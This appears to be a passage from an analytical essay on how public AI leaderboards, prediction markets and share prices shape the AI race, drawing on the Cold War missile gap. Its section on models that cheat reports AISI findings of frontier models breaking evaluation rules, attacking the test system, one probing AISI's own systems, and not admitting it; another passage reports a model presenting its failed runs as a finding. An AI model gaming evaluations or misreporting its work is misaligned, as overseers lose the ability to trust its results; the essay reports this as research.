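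Better intelligence gradually corrected the error. From 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union and found very few missile sites, but the Air Force could argue that the missiles were in the parts not photographed. The flights over Soviet territory stopped when the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960. That August, an American Corona satellite returned film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Because the missiles needed large sites, analysts could be increasingly confident that areas with no visible sites had no missiles. By September 1961, they had photographs from several more satellites and information from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West.

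### What the false belief changed

The official estimates were secret, but leaks and speculation reached the public. In August 1958 the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop told readers to expect 1,000 Soviet ICBMs in 1961, against 70 American ones. Two weeks later Senator John F. Kennedy warned the Senate about the missile gap, and he used the issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. He won, but the election was so close that almost any issue might have decided it, so his victory is little evidence of the missile gap's importance.

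President Eisenhower had seen the U-2 photographs and doubted that the danger was so great. In November 1957 an advisory panel, the Gaither committee, recommended about $44 billion of extra defence spending over several years, much of it for shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of the programme, but in January 1958 he asked Congress for about $1.3 billion, largely for missiles and for protecting bombers. He could not easily answer his critics in public because he wanted to keep the spy flights secret.

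The people with the best information therefore worried less than many who relied on public claims. This fits the idea that publishing who is ahead mainly affects outsiders. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Eisenhower also worried more about the cost of defence than many of his critics did.

Soon after Kennedy took office, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters there was no missile gap. The White House quickly distanced itself from the remark. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more money for missiles that could survive a surprise attack, and increased the planned number of Polaris missile submarines from 19 to 29. The September estimate removed any remaining reason to think the Soviet Union was ahead, and in October McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described the American advantage.

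The United States kept building missiles after the belief in a missile gap was shown to be false. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 41 Polaris submarines, which could carry 656 missiles. If the belief had been driving the spending, the correction should have led to cuts. The correction may have come too late, after contractors, the armed forces and members of Congress had committed themselves to the programmes. Or the belief may have mattered less than other motives, such as the wish for weapons that could survive an attack.

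McNamara gave another explanation for the American buildup in a 1967 speech. In 1961 the Soviet Union had few missiles but could have built many more, and even an accurate count of existing missiles could not show whether it would. The United States therefore prepared for a larger Soviet force. McNamara said the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

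The missile gap is good evidence that a false claim about who is ahead can become a major political issue and add to the pressure for spending, but weaker evidence about how many missiles were built because of the claim. Even the spending in 1958 was partly a response to Sputnik, a real Soviet success that everyone could see.

Revealing the true missile balance may also have encouraged the Soviet Union to take risks. After Gilpatric's speech, Khrushchev could no longer hide how far behind the Soviet Union was. In 1962 he secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, which led to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Historians usually include the American missile lead among his reasons, along with the defence of Cuba. An accurate public ranking can push the side that is behind to take risks, even if it reassures the leader.

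### Which case AI rankings resemble

AI leaderboards resemble the missile gap more than the semiconductor roadmap. They report who is ahead, and investors and officials who cannot easily judge for themselves may act on them. Competitors and their suppliers wrote the roadmap together, and it contained hundreds of technical details rather than a ranking of companies. A chip-equipment maker could learn from it which machine to build and by when. An AI company that falls to third place on Arena learns much less about what to do next.

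Leaderboards, however, are easier to check than Soviet missile numbers were. Anyone who doubts a released model's score can try the model, so an error as large as the missile gap is unlikely to last for years. Claims about unreleased models or another country's secret plans are harder to check. An official who hears that China is about to overtake the United States in AI is in a similar position to a senator who heard about the missile gap in 1958, and may also confuse what a rival could do with what it has decided to do.

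Forecasts of AI progress are more like Moore's law before the roadmaps. If every company expects models to keep improving at the recent pace, each may plan to match that pace for fear that the others will, and a promise can become a requirement, as it did in van Lente's cases. AI companies have no equivalent of the semiconductor roadmap, which set out detailed technical targets that rivals had agreed on for the next 15 years. The strongest evidence that planning sped up chipmakers therefore applies only partly to AI. It applies best to suppliers, such as chipmakers and power companies, that invest years ahead because they expect AI companies to need more chips and electricity.

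Chip companies did not slow down until technical problems and costs forced them to, even though they had a forum to plan together, a partial exemption from antitrust law for joint research, and roadmaps that forecast a slower cycle. AI companies that want a slower pace would probably need more than a published schedule, because each would have to be confident that its rivals were following it.

Neither case shows that public rankings or forecasts reduce safety work. The semiconductor roadmaps had a working group on environment, safety and health from 1992, so a shared timetable can include safety goals. But Flamm measured prices and the time between nodes, and did not examine whether companies did less safety testing when they sped up. A chip that fails because its maker hurried usually costs the maker money and rarely endangers anyone else.

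Haste in the missile race helped cause at least one disaster. In October 1960 Soviet engineers were rushing to test a new ICBM before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. They worked on faults while the missile was fully fuelled, and it exploded on the launch pad, killing dozens of people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces. The accident is evidence that racing can be dangerous, but public claims about who was ahead do not explain it, because Soviet leaders already knew they were behind and American newspapers were reporting that they were ahead.

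## Leaderboard data: how AI companies respond to being ranked

An AI company can look stronger by tuning its models to the tests that leaderboards use, much as Khrushchev made the Soviet Union look stronger by boasting about missiles it did not have. Sociologists call it *reactivity* when people and organisations change their behaviour because they are measured. The best-documented cases involve Arena, whose critics have examined its voting data in detail.

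### How votes become scores

Arena could simply publish how often each model wins its blind votes, but a model that mostly met weak opponents would then look too good. It instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a score and predicts every vote from the gap between two scores. A model that is d points ahead should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

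Arena picks the scores that best fit the recorded votes. Suppose model A beats B in 60% of votes, and B beats C in 60%. Each result corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, so A is about 141 points ahead of C and should beat it 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. This prediction can be wrong if C is good at the questions A answers badly.

The gaps at the top of the table are tiny. In the week to 6 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507 points and its older Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site. A two-point lead means winning 50.3% of votes between the two models. The margins of error were 5 points for the first score and 4 for the second, so the order could easily have been reversed. Reducing the margin of error to the size of the gap would take about 116,000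 votes directly between the two models, whereas Fable 5 had 27,189 votes against all its opponents combined.

The tenth model had 1,492 points. The leader's advantage over it was larger than the margin of error, so it was probably real, but it amounts to winning 52 of every 100 votes between the two. Fable 5.1, a newcomer, ranked third with only 2,906 votes. Its margin of error was 11 points, a range that included the scores of every model from first place to about eighth.

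Scores can be further apart on Arena's other tables. In web development that week, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 35 points ahead of the second model and 172 ahead of the tenth, which it should beat 73% of the time. OpenAI had no model in the top ten for text. Ordinary questions may no longer separate the best models well, and journalists and gamblers watch the text table most.

### Choosing the best of 27

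*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) covers 2 million Arena votes and 243 models from 42 developers. Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few large developers had tested many unreleased model variants on Arena and published only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 variants in a single month before it released Llama 4. Arena, then called LMArena, did not dispute the count of 27 in its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

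A developer that tests many variants and keeps the best one gets a higher score even if all the variants are equally good, because some of them will be lucky. The average gain depends on how many variants it tests and how widely their scores vary. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the gains in Arena points are:

| Variants tested | Standard deviation of 5 points | Standard deviation of 10 points |
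|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 |

LMArena objected to a graph in which private testing raised a score by more than 100 points. The graph came from a simulation whose standard deviation Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. The objection is fair because doubling the standard deviation doubles the gain.

The September table gives a more realistic figure. One of Meta's models had a margin of error of 10 points after 3,240 votes. That is about two standard deviations, so chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 5 points. This agrees with LMArena's own analysis, which put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena called this gain minimal, but it would have lifted September's tenth model to fourth place. If the variants also differ in quality, so that the standard deviation is 10 points, the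 best of 27 gains about 20 points, more than the 15 that separated first place from tenth.

LMArena also argued that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. This is true of the part due to luck, since a lucky bonus of 11 points after 3,000 votes shrinks to about 1 point after 30,000 if the early votes continue to count. But by then the company has announced its launch and the press has reported the score.

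Real differences between variants persist. LMArena thinks it is good for a developer to use votes to find its best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the developer finds the model that Arena's voters like most, which may be no better for anyone else. Willison raised the same issue when he asked whether the developer of a model family that had done well on Arena had mainly gamed the benchmark or built models that score highly everywhere. This cannot be determined from vote counts, because a vote records only which answer the voter preferred.

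In one of their own tests, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to LMArena twice, and it scored 1,069 and 1,054. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error, about 20 points or more, overlapped, so the two scores do not contradict each other. But a developer that could choose which score to publish would have published the higher one.

### Who gets the data

Companies whose models appear more often on Arena collect more questions and votes, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%. They estimated that 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%, and another 41 models with fully open-source licences shared 8.9%.

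LMArena replied that open models' true share was 40.9%, and that its critics had left out models such as Meta's Llama. This dispute is mostly about definitions, since the two open groups in the paper add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena did not dispute the shares of Google and OpenAI. It explained that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of them. Singh and colleagues found that models from OpenAI or Google could appear in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

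To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model to judge the answers. If human voters responded in the same way, the improvement would equal about 200 points on Arena, which is hard to believe when the top ten models are 15 points apart. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena's questions helps a model with similar questions, but it doesn't show how far a model would rise on the leaderboard.

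They also disagreed about favouritism. LMArena said that any developer may test as many private variants as its capacity allows, and that larger labs test more because they build more. It said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also said it had helped Cohere, the AI company where several of the paper's contributors worked, to test nine unreleased models since January 2025, at least twice as many as OpenAI or xAI. This is weak evidence against favouritism, because Cohere had done no private testing until its researchers began submitting variants for this study. A small developer could also have read the policy without realising that a rival might test 27 variants at once.

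Cohere's models compete on Arena, so the critics had an interest in the result too. They became suspicious in November 2024, when one of their models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

Finally, Singh and colleagues complained that Arena had retired 205 of the 243 models without telling the developers, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena stops matching a retired model against others, so its score depends on older questions than its rivals' scores do. About 64% of the silently retired models were open. LMArena did not contest these numbers and promised to mark retired models clearly.

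### Llama 4 and what Arena changed

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417 for its Maverick model, which put it second on Arena. That score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version developers could download came 32nd when Arena tested it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out a few weeks later.

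The version of Llama 4 that came second on Arena was not available to people who downloaded the model, so Meta's benefit from submitting it came mainly from the public score. This makes the case unusually clear evidence that publishing a ranking affects what companies do. A company that tunes its released product to users' tastes may just be responding to its customers, and would do the same without a published ranking.

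Arena updated its policy after the Llama 4 dispute and announced further changes in its reply to Singh and colleagues. It said it would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. By September 2026, Arena was using a similar label, "preliminary", for a new Google model in the weekly table.

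The provisional label is a modest remedy. Before this change, Arena published a model's score once it had 2,000 votes, counting from the start of private testing. At that point, luck would add about 12 points to the score of the highest-scoring of 27 variants. Another 2,000 votes would halve that boost, so the label would come off while luck still added about 6 points.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private result permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. By the calculation above, three variants would gain a developer 4 to 8 points. Arena's announced plans included neither change, and it said it had always published results only for models the public can use.

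As a different remedy, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested ranking models by their usage on OpenRouter, a service that lets companies switch between models and publishes how much its customers use each one. Willison quotes Karpathy's argument that these customers have real tasks to do. Such a ranking is harder to win by pleasing casual voters, though a developer could still climb it by cutting prices.

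### Why tuning never settles down

Companies may tune for a benchmark without dishonest intent, because they lose places to rivals if they don't. Chen, Zhang and Hardt model this as a game in *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026). The benchmark's designer first sets the rules. The developers, who know how good one another's models are, then simultaneously choose how much effort to put into tuning for the benchmark. Each developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of its effort.

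Suppose A's model scores 3 points higher than B's on a benchmark, first place is worth 10, second place is worth nothing, and each extra point costs 1. If neither company has tuned its model, B can spend slightly more than 3 on tuning, take first place and gain almost 7. A would then want to spend a little to retake first place. They can't settle at a higher level of spending either, because the company in second place would rather have spent nothing, and the winner would then rather have spent less. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove that this is generally true of current benchmarks.

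Chen and colleagues propose *tune-before-test*, in which the benchmark's designer trains every model on the same small amount of material from the benchmark before scoring it. The first bit of tuning usually helps most, so once every model has had it, further tuning achieves little. If it now costs B 12 to close the 3-point gap, B will not try, and A has no need to defend its lead. Chen and colleagues prove that under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, in which no developer does extra tuning and the ranking reflects the models' real quality. In a case study of one benchmark, after every model had received 3,000 training steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change the ranking.

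The designer has to be able to train the models, which is easy when anyone can download them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their best models for download, so the designer would need their cooperation. The method also suits fixed benchmarks better than Arena. In the game, tuning only raises a model's score, whereas a change that pleases Arena's voters may also please customers.

The game resembles Armstrong's race with public knowledge, except that a close runner-up gives up money and effort instead of safety.

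### Arena's customers and backers

Arena began selling its analyses in September 2025. Its annualized revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. According to Constantin, its chief executive has acknowledged that customers pay for what they use, so this revenue may not recur. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and $3.1 billion in October, when it raised another $200 million, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

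The amount that developers and other businesses spend on these analyses suggests that they care what Arena's voters think. The revenue does not show how many want a higher rank and how many want a better product. In Arena's own announcement, *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos counts more than 82 million votes, far more than the 10 million that Constantin reported. The votes are therefore also a large source of information about what people like.

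In March, TechCrunch (2026) introduced an interview with Arena's founders by asking how they could stay neutral when the companies they rank also back them. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, which led the October funding round, do not build AI models, but Lightspeed has invested in Anthropic and Khosla in OpenAI. Each firm could therefore gain if the company it backs ranked first. Developers that buy Arena's analyses have a more direct interest in its rankings.

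Arena's founders answer that its structure keeps it neutral and that developers cannot game it as they might a fixed test, because visitors keep asking new questions. In its October funding announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena called itself the neutral third party the world needs. New questions stop a developer from memorising the answers, but it can still learn what voters like, as Meta did with Llama 4.

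Singh and colleagues accused Arena of giving some developers better access, which is a less serious charge than selling places in the ranking. Arena has a strong reason to be honest, since customers wouldn't pay for its analyses if they stopped believing its scores. Its financial interest may affect which rules it chooses more than how it counts votes. A strict limit on private testing, for example, would restrict a service that its largest customers use. Arena has since added tests of factual accuracy and longer tasks, and an Alignment Index that ranks models on their conduct, so its rankings depend less on voters' taste than they did in 2025.

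### High rank and useful work

Even without tuning, a high rank can mislead, because a composite index can hide differences that matter to customers. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1's overall score had risen to 166 by late October, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Presumably Epoch AI had re-estimated the score with new data, as it regularly does.

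Epoch AI has also given models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Its staff graded the results against the standards they set for one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. A colleague would have had to reject or revise every result, so the scores do not mean that either model could do 65% of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra planned an experiment so badly that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

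Newer versions of both models came out soon afterwards and were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that, on Epoch AI's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. A customer who looked only at the index would have missed this difference of 17 percentage points. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task.

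That result comes from a handful of tasks at one small organisation. Epoch AI also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and leaving it out makes the models look less useful than they are. Other kinds of work can give the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, although that model did badly at software engineering.

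When the top models are this close, the choice of tests can decide which company comes first. So a board that demands a faster release after its company drops to second place may be reacting to the mix of tests in an index rather than to a difference that would make customers leave.

### Models that cheat by themselves

A model can also get an undeserved score without its developer's help. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. AISI counted an action as cheating if it broke a test's rules about what the model may attack or used a shortcut that the test was not meant to allow.

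All five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes tried to cheat, although nobody had told them to. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked the computer running the test. One model, given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, setting off a security alert.

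AISI used another AI model to detect the cheating. It can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher. Asking the models themselves was less reliable because they did not consistently admit what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a great deal.

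Successful cheating could easily change a close ranking. Suppose one model solves 60 of 100 tasks without cheating and passes another five by cheating, while a second model solves 63 without cheating. A leaderboard that checks only the final answers would rank the first model higher, by 65 to 63. AISI's staff read the transcripts of its published capability tests to prevent this, and they know of no successful cheating in those results. When the independent evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's cheating significantly affected the evaluation. The staff of a public leaderboard that scores hundreds of models may not have time to read the transcripts.

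These findings are about how models behave, and AISI did not examine whether competition for rank caused that behavior. Training a model hard to pass tests might teach it to look for shortcuts, but a developer with no interest in leaderboards could make the same mistake.

### Tuning for rank and cutting corners

Meta's experimental Maverick and its 27 private variants are strong evidence that a company will adjust its models to win a higher public rank. When a company makes smaller changes, or only buys Arena's analyses, it is harder to tell whether it wants a high rank or wants to please customers.

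Neither kind of tuning in itself means cutting corners on safety. Singh and colleagues counted votes, variants and retired models, but had no data on how long companies spent on safety testing. The Llama 4 case comes closest, because Meta did not make the difference between the two versions clear enough. That obscured how good its model was, but there is no sign that Meta hid a danger.

Tuning for rank could slow a company down. Collecting a few thousand votes on each of 27 variants takes time, and engineers who work on a chatty version of a model have less time to build the next one. A company that has fallen behind might also tune for rank instead of making faster progress, if it can recover its place by changing the style of its model's answers.

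The opposite could happen if the engineers who tune a model would otherwise have tested its safety, or if voters reward unsafe behaviour. A voter who asks for something dangerous may prefer a model that provides it over one that refuses. A developer that keeps the most popular of 27 variants might then select weaker safeguards without intending to. Arena and the developers could check this by running the same safety tests on every private variant and comparing the results with the votes. If the variants that won the most votes also refused the fewest dangerous requests, competing for rank would be making models less safe, even if no company had shortened its safety tests.

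Faster releases could also leave outside evaluators too little time. AISI warns that pressure to keep up may prevent evaluators from checking results carefully enough to catch cheating. A company that gave evaluators less time because a rival had just moved ahead would be cutting corners, but only a record of its decisions could show that this was the reason.

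## Betting markets, published forecasts and investment

Arena's scores also settle the monthly bets on which company has the "best AI model". These betting markets are small. Share prices, customers' choices and government budgets involve far more money, so whether publishing a company's standing speeds up the race depends more on them.

### What a contract on the "best AI model" pays for

Polymarket's contract for January 2026 covered eleven named companies. Under the rules given in Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*, a "Yes" share in a company paid $1 if that company owned the model with the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on 31 January.

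The rules also specify that the contract uses scores with style control turned off. This setting, which Arena leaves on by default, adjusts scores to account for features such as an answer's length and formatting. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of November?* describes a separate contract for November 2025 that used the default setting. If the two settings had produced different leaders, a trader could have won a bet on a company in one market and lost the same bet in the other.

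Polymarket has since changed its rules, and its competitor Kalshi uses different ones. Kalshi's terms are in *TOPMODEL* for bets on a particular model and in *TOPAI* for bets on a company. Polymarket Explorer gives Polymarket's rules for the end of 2026.

| Contract | What wins | When | If models tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, January 2026 | The company with the highest score | Noon on 31 January | Alphabetical order of companies |
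| Polymarket, end of 2026 | The company with the highest rank | Noon on 31 December | Higher unrounded score, then alphabetical order |
| Kalshi, by model | The model with the highest rank | 10 a.m. on the chosen date | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release |
| Kalshi, by company | Any company that ranks first | 10 a.m. on any day before the deadline | No payout for a shared first place |

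These details affect who gets paid. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), Google won Polymarket's contract for October 2026, but all three models Kalshi had listed for that month lost.

The price of such a contract is a forecast of rank, so it can imply near certainty even when the difference in quality is tiny. Suppose a company leads by 10 points with a week to go, and the gap typically changes by about 5 points in a week (one standard deviation). The leader then has about a 98% chance of still being first, although voters would prefer its answers to the runner-up's only 51.4% of the time.

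A company can also improve its odds without improving its best model, by having several models near the top of the rankings. On 24 November 2026, Polymarket's price implied a 97.25% chance that Google would win that month. Google had the top three models on the text leaderboard, with 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523 points, and any of them could have secured the win.

Contracts on other AI milestones have similar limits. The Information reported odds of 11% to 15% on Kalshi and Polymarket that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year. A company could make that announcement without having AGI, or have AGI and not announce it.

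### How much traders bet, and how well they predict

Accrue shows $29.0 million of trading in the January contract, and DeFi Rate, which takes its numbers from Polymarket's own data feed, shows $28.97 million. About half of this trading was in bets on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, and Mistral, a French AI lab. Only $1.7 million, or 6%, was in bets on Google, which won. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* shows a similar pattern for the October 2025 contract, with more trading in Microsoft than in any other company.

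Some traders may have bet against these outsiders to earn a small, nearly safe return, as they would from a short-term bond. Whatever the reason, the total volume is a poor measure of how much money people were willing to stake on their opinion of the leading companies.

Trading has also declined. Polymarket's monthly volume peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and was $4.2 million in October 2026. Kalshi's fell from $3.2 million in February to less than $100,000 in October.

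In PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football*, a Kalshi spokesperson called the exchange's markets a "source of truth" about AI progress. But in December 2025, Polymarket's prices gave Google a 74% chance of leading at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance of leading at the end of June, The Deep View reported, and Anthropic won both times. These results show how quickly a headline about Google winning the 2026 race can go out of date. They don't prove that the prices were bad, because a 74% forecast should fail about a quarter of the time, and a single strong model from Anthropic could have upset both forecasts.

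Traders can also misread the rankings they bet on. Raab (2025) described a day trader who noticed that other people had misunderstood a ranking site that seemed to favour OpenAI's GPT-5, and who made $10,000 in a few hours in August 2025 by betting against the model.

### Insiders and fake votes

OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets including Polymarket, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not say what the employee had bet on. In May 2026, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with fraud and money laundering, alleging that he had used confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. His bets were on what people were searching for on Google, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026),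 and not on the ranking of AI models.

Insider trading could still matter for the race, because it can make prices reveal information that leaderboards do not. As Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* points out, prediction markets have tried to attract people with inside information because their bets make prices more informative. If an engineer knows that an unreleased model is very strong and bets on it, competitors may notice the price rising. In Armstrong's race model, such news can change a rival's choices, since the rival cannot yet test the unreleased model.

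One possible example involves the release date of GPT-5. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) notes that the price of a contract on when OpenAI would release the model began to rise four days before the release. The traders may have had inside information or picked up on public hints. Either way, four days is too short for a rival to do much beyond changing the date of its own announcement.

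Bettors might also try to change the ranking itself. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) studies how fake votes could distort rankings like Arena's and how to prevent this. An anonymous gambler has claimed to have profited from rigging Arena's votes, but this is unconfirmed.

Kalshi's AI contracts ignore any corrections to Arena's ranking made after a fixed deadline, so they could pay out on a ranking that is later corrected. This happened with a music bet in June 2026. A song suddenly reached first place on Spotify's American chart, and Kalshi paid out on a bet that it would. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. Castle, which sells protection against bots and so has an interest in such stories, acknowledges that there is no public proof that a bettor bought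 the streams.

Companies have little reason to plan around these prices. An AI company can look at Arena's scores directly, and it knows more than most traders about its own next model. Newspapers report the odds on AI, so Asterisk's suggestion that only bettors may use prediction markets is too strong here, but press coverage affects a board's decisions only indirectly. There is much better evidence of employees using company secrets to bet, as in the insider cases, than of companies using betting odds to set their plans.

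### DeepSeek and the fall in chip shares

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, its app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion in market value, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026).

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares this episode with Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Taboga, who works at the Italian central bank, measured how far share prices moved over a few days around each event, without trying to remove the effect of other news.

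| Share or index | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not listed | −35.1% |

The timing of the price moves in January 2025 suggests that public attention mattered. DeepSeek had published its estimate of the base model's training cost, about $5.6 million, in December, and R1's test scores had been available for a week. Prices moved only after the app became popular and outside analyses circulated. Investors may have needed a week to work out what R1 meant, but they might have taken longer, or reacted less, if nobody had been talking about it.

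The pattern of losses suggests that investors were reacting to R1's cost more than to its rank. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 without clearly overtaking it, but DeepSeek charged about a twenty-seventh as much for R1 as OpenAI charged for an earlier version of o1. If companies could build and run good models this cheaply, they might need fewer chips. That would explain why Nvidia, which does not compete on the leaderboards, lost far more than Google or Microsoft, while Meta's shares rose.

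The shock made investors less willing to pay for shares in Nvidia, which supplied chips for the AI race, even though news that a rival has caught up is supposed to attract money to the race. Investors soon changed their minds, and their fear of weak demand for chips did not become self-fulfilling. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later, as cheaper AI led people to use much more of it.

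### Kimi K3 and Gemini 3

The release of Kimi K3 is better evidence that rank affects market value. The model came third on Artificial Analysis' index with 57 points, and cost about as much as other leading models. It displaced Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 as the highest-scoring open-weight model on the index, and Zhipu's market value fell by more than a third in two days.

Investors valued the company much lower once a competitor had a better model, even though GLM-5.2 had not become worse. It still produced text more than five times as fast as K3, and running it through the index's tests cost $712, compared with $2,437 for K3. The wider market fell only slightly, so the week's other news, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, is unlikely to explain most of the fall in the company's value.

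This shows that a company's relative standing can matter a great deal to its investors, but the published index itself may not have mattered, because K3 could take Zhipu's customers whether or not anyone ranked the two models. Taboga argues that Zhipu and MiniMax were vulnerable because they depended on selling models. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open-weight models, but they have other large businesses, and none of them lost more than 1.3%.

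Moonshot, meanwhile, was reportedly preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $30 billion, or 100 times its annual recurring revenue. A company that moves up the rankings can therefore find it easier to raise money while the one it displaced finds it harder. The total amount of money in the race could stay the same.

Google's Gemini 3 is a less similar case than it first seems, because Google already led Arena's text table when it released the model on 18 November 2025. In the monthly results that DeFi Rate collected, Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro was first at the end of August, September and October, and Gemini 3 Pro was first at the end of November, December and January. Alphabet's shares rose by more than a tenth within a week of the release, and many people concluded that Google had overtaken OpenAI, which soon declared an internal "code red".

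So a change at the top of that table cannot explain the rise in Alphabet's shares. Other rankings may have changed, though, and Gemini 3's lead was large enough for people to notice. Alphabet had other good news that month. The investment company Berkshire Hathaway had just disclosed a large stake in it, and the press reported that Meta was considering buying Google's AI chips.

Anthropic won eight of Polymarket's 15 monthly contracts from August 2025 to October 2026, Google won seven, and OpenAI won none. OpenAI remained one of the leading AI companies throughout, so a company can evidently attract customers and investment without topping the ranking that bettors watch most.

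### What happens across many releases

Single episodes are hard to interpret because other news arrives at the same time. An event study reduces this problem by averaging price changes around many similar events.

Björkegren examined 47 AI model releases from late 2022 to 2025 and found that investors reacted differently to closed models than to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Relative to its trend, the interest rate on 30-year American government bonds was 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower 15 trading days after the release of a closed model than 15 trading days before. It rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around the release of open-weight models.

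Björkegren then divided the models by their Arena scores and by how far each was from the best score at the time, but neither made a meaningful difference. If investors had been reacting mainly to the ranking, models that set a new record should have had a larger effect than models that came out far behind.

Bond prices reflect expectations about the whole economy, so they are a poor measure of whether one AI company is gaining on another. Björkegren also looked at the shares of American technology companies, but the results were too noisy to support a conclusion.

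*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compared companies whose share prices had closely tracked the use of AI with companies whose prices had not. In the days around 29 major releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, the first group's shares outperformed the second's by an average of 0.7% to 1.2%, depending on the number of days counted and after allowing for movements in the whole market. The difference was smaller around less important releases.

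A strong new model appears to raise the value of companies across the AI industry, whoever made it. Higher valuations can attract investment and speed up development even if no company's rank changes. Leaderboards may contribute by helping investors recognise a strong model, but investors can also learn of its strength from the developer's announcement or by trying it.

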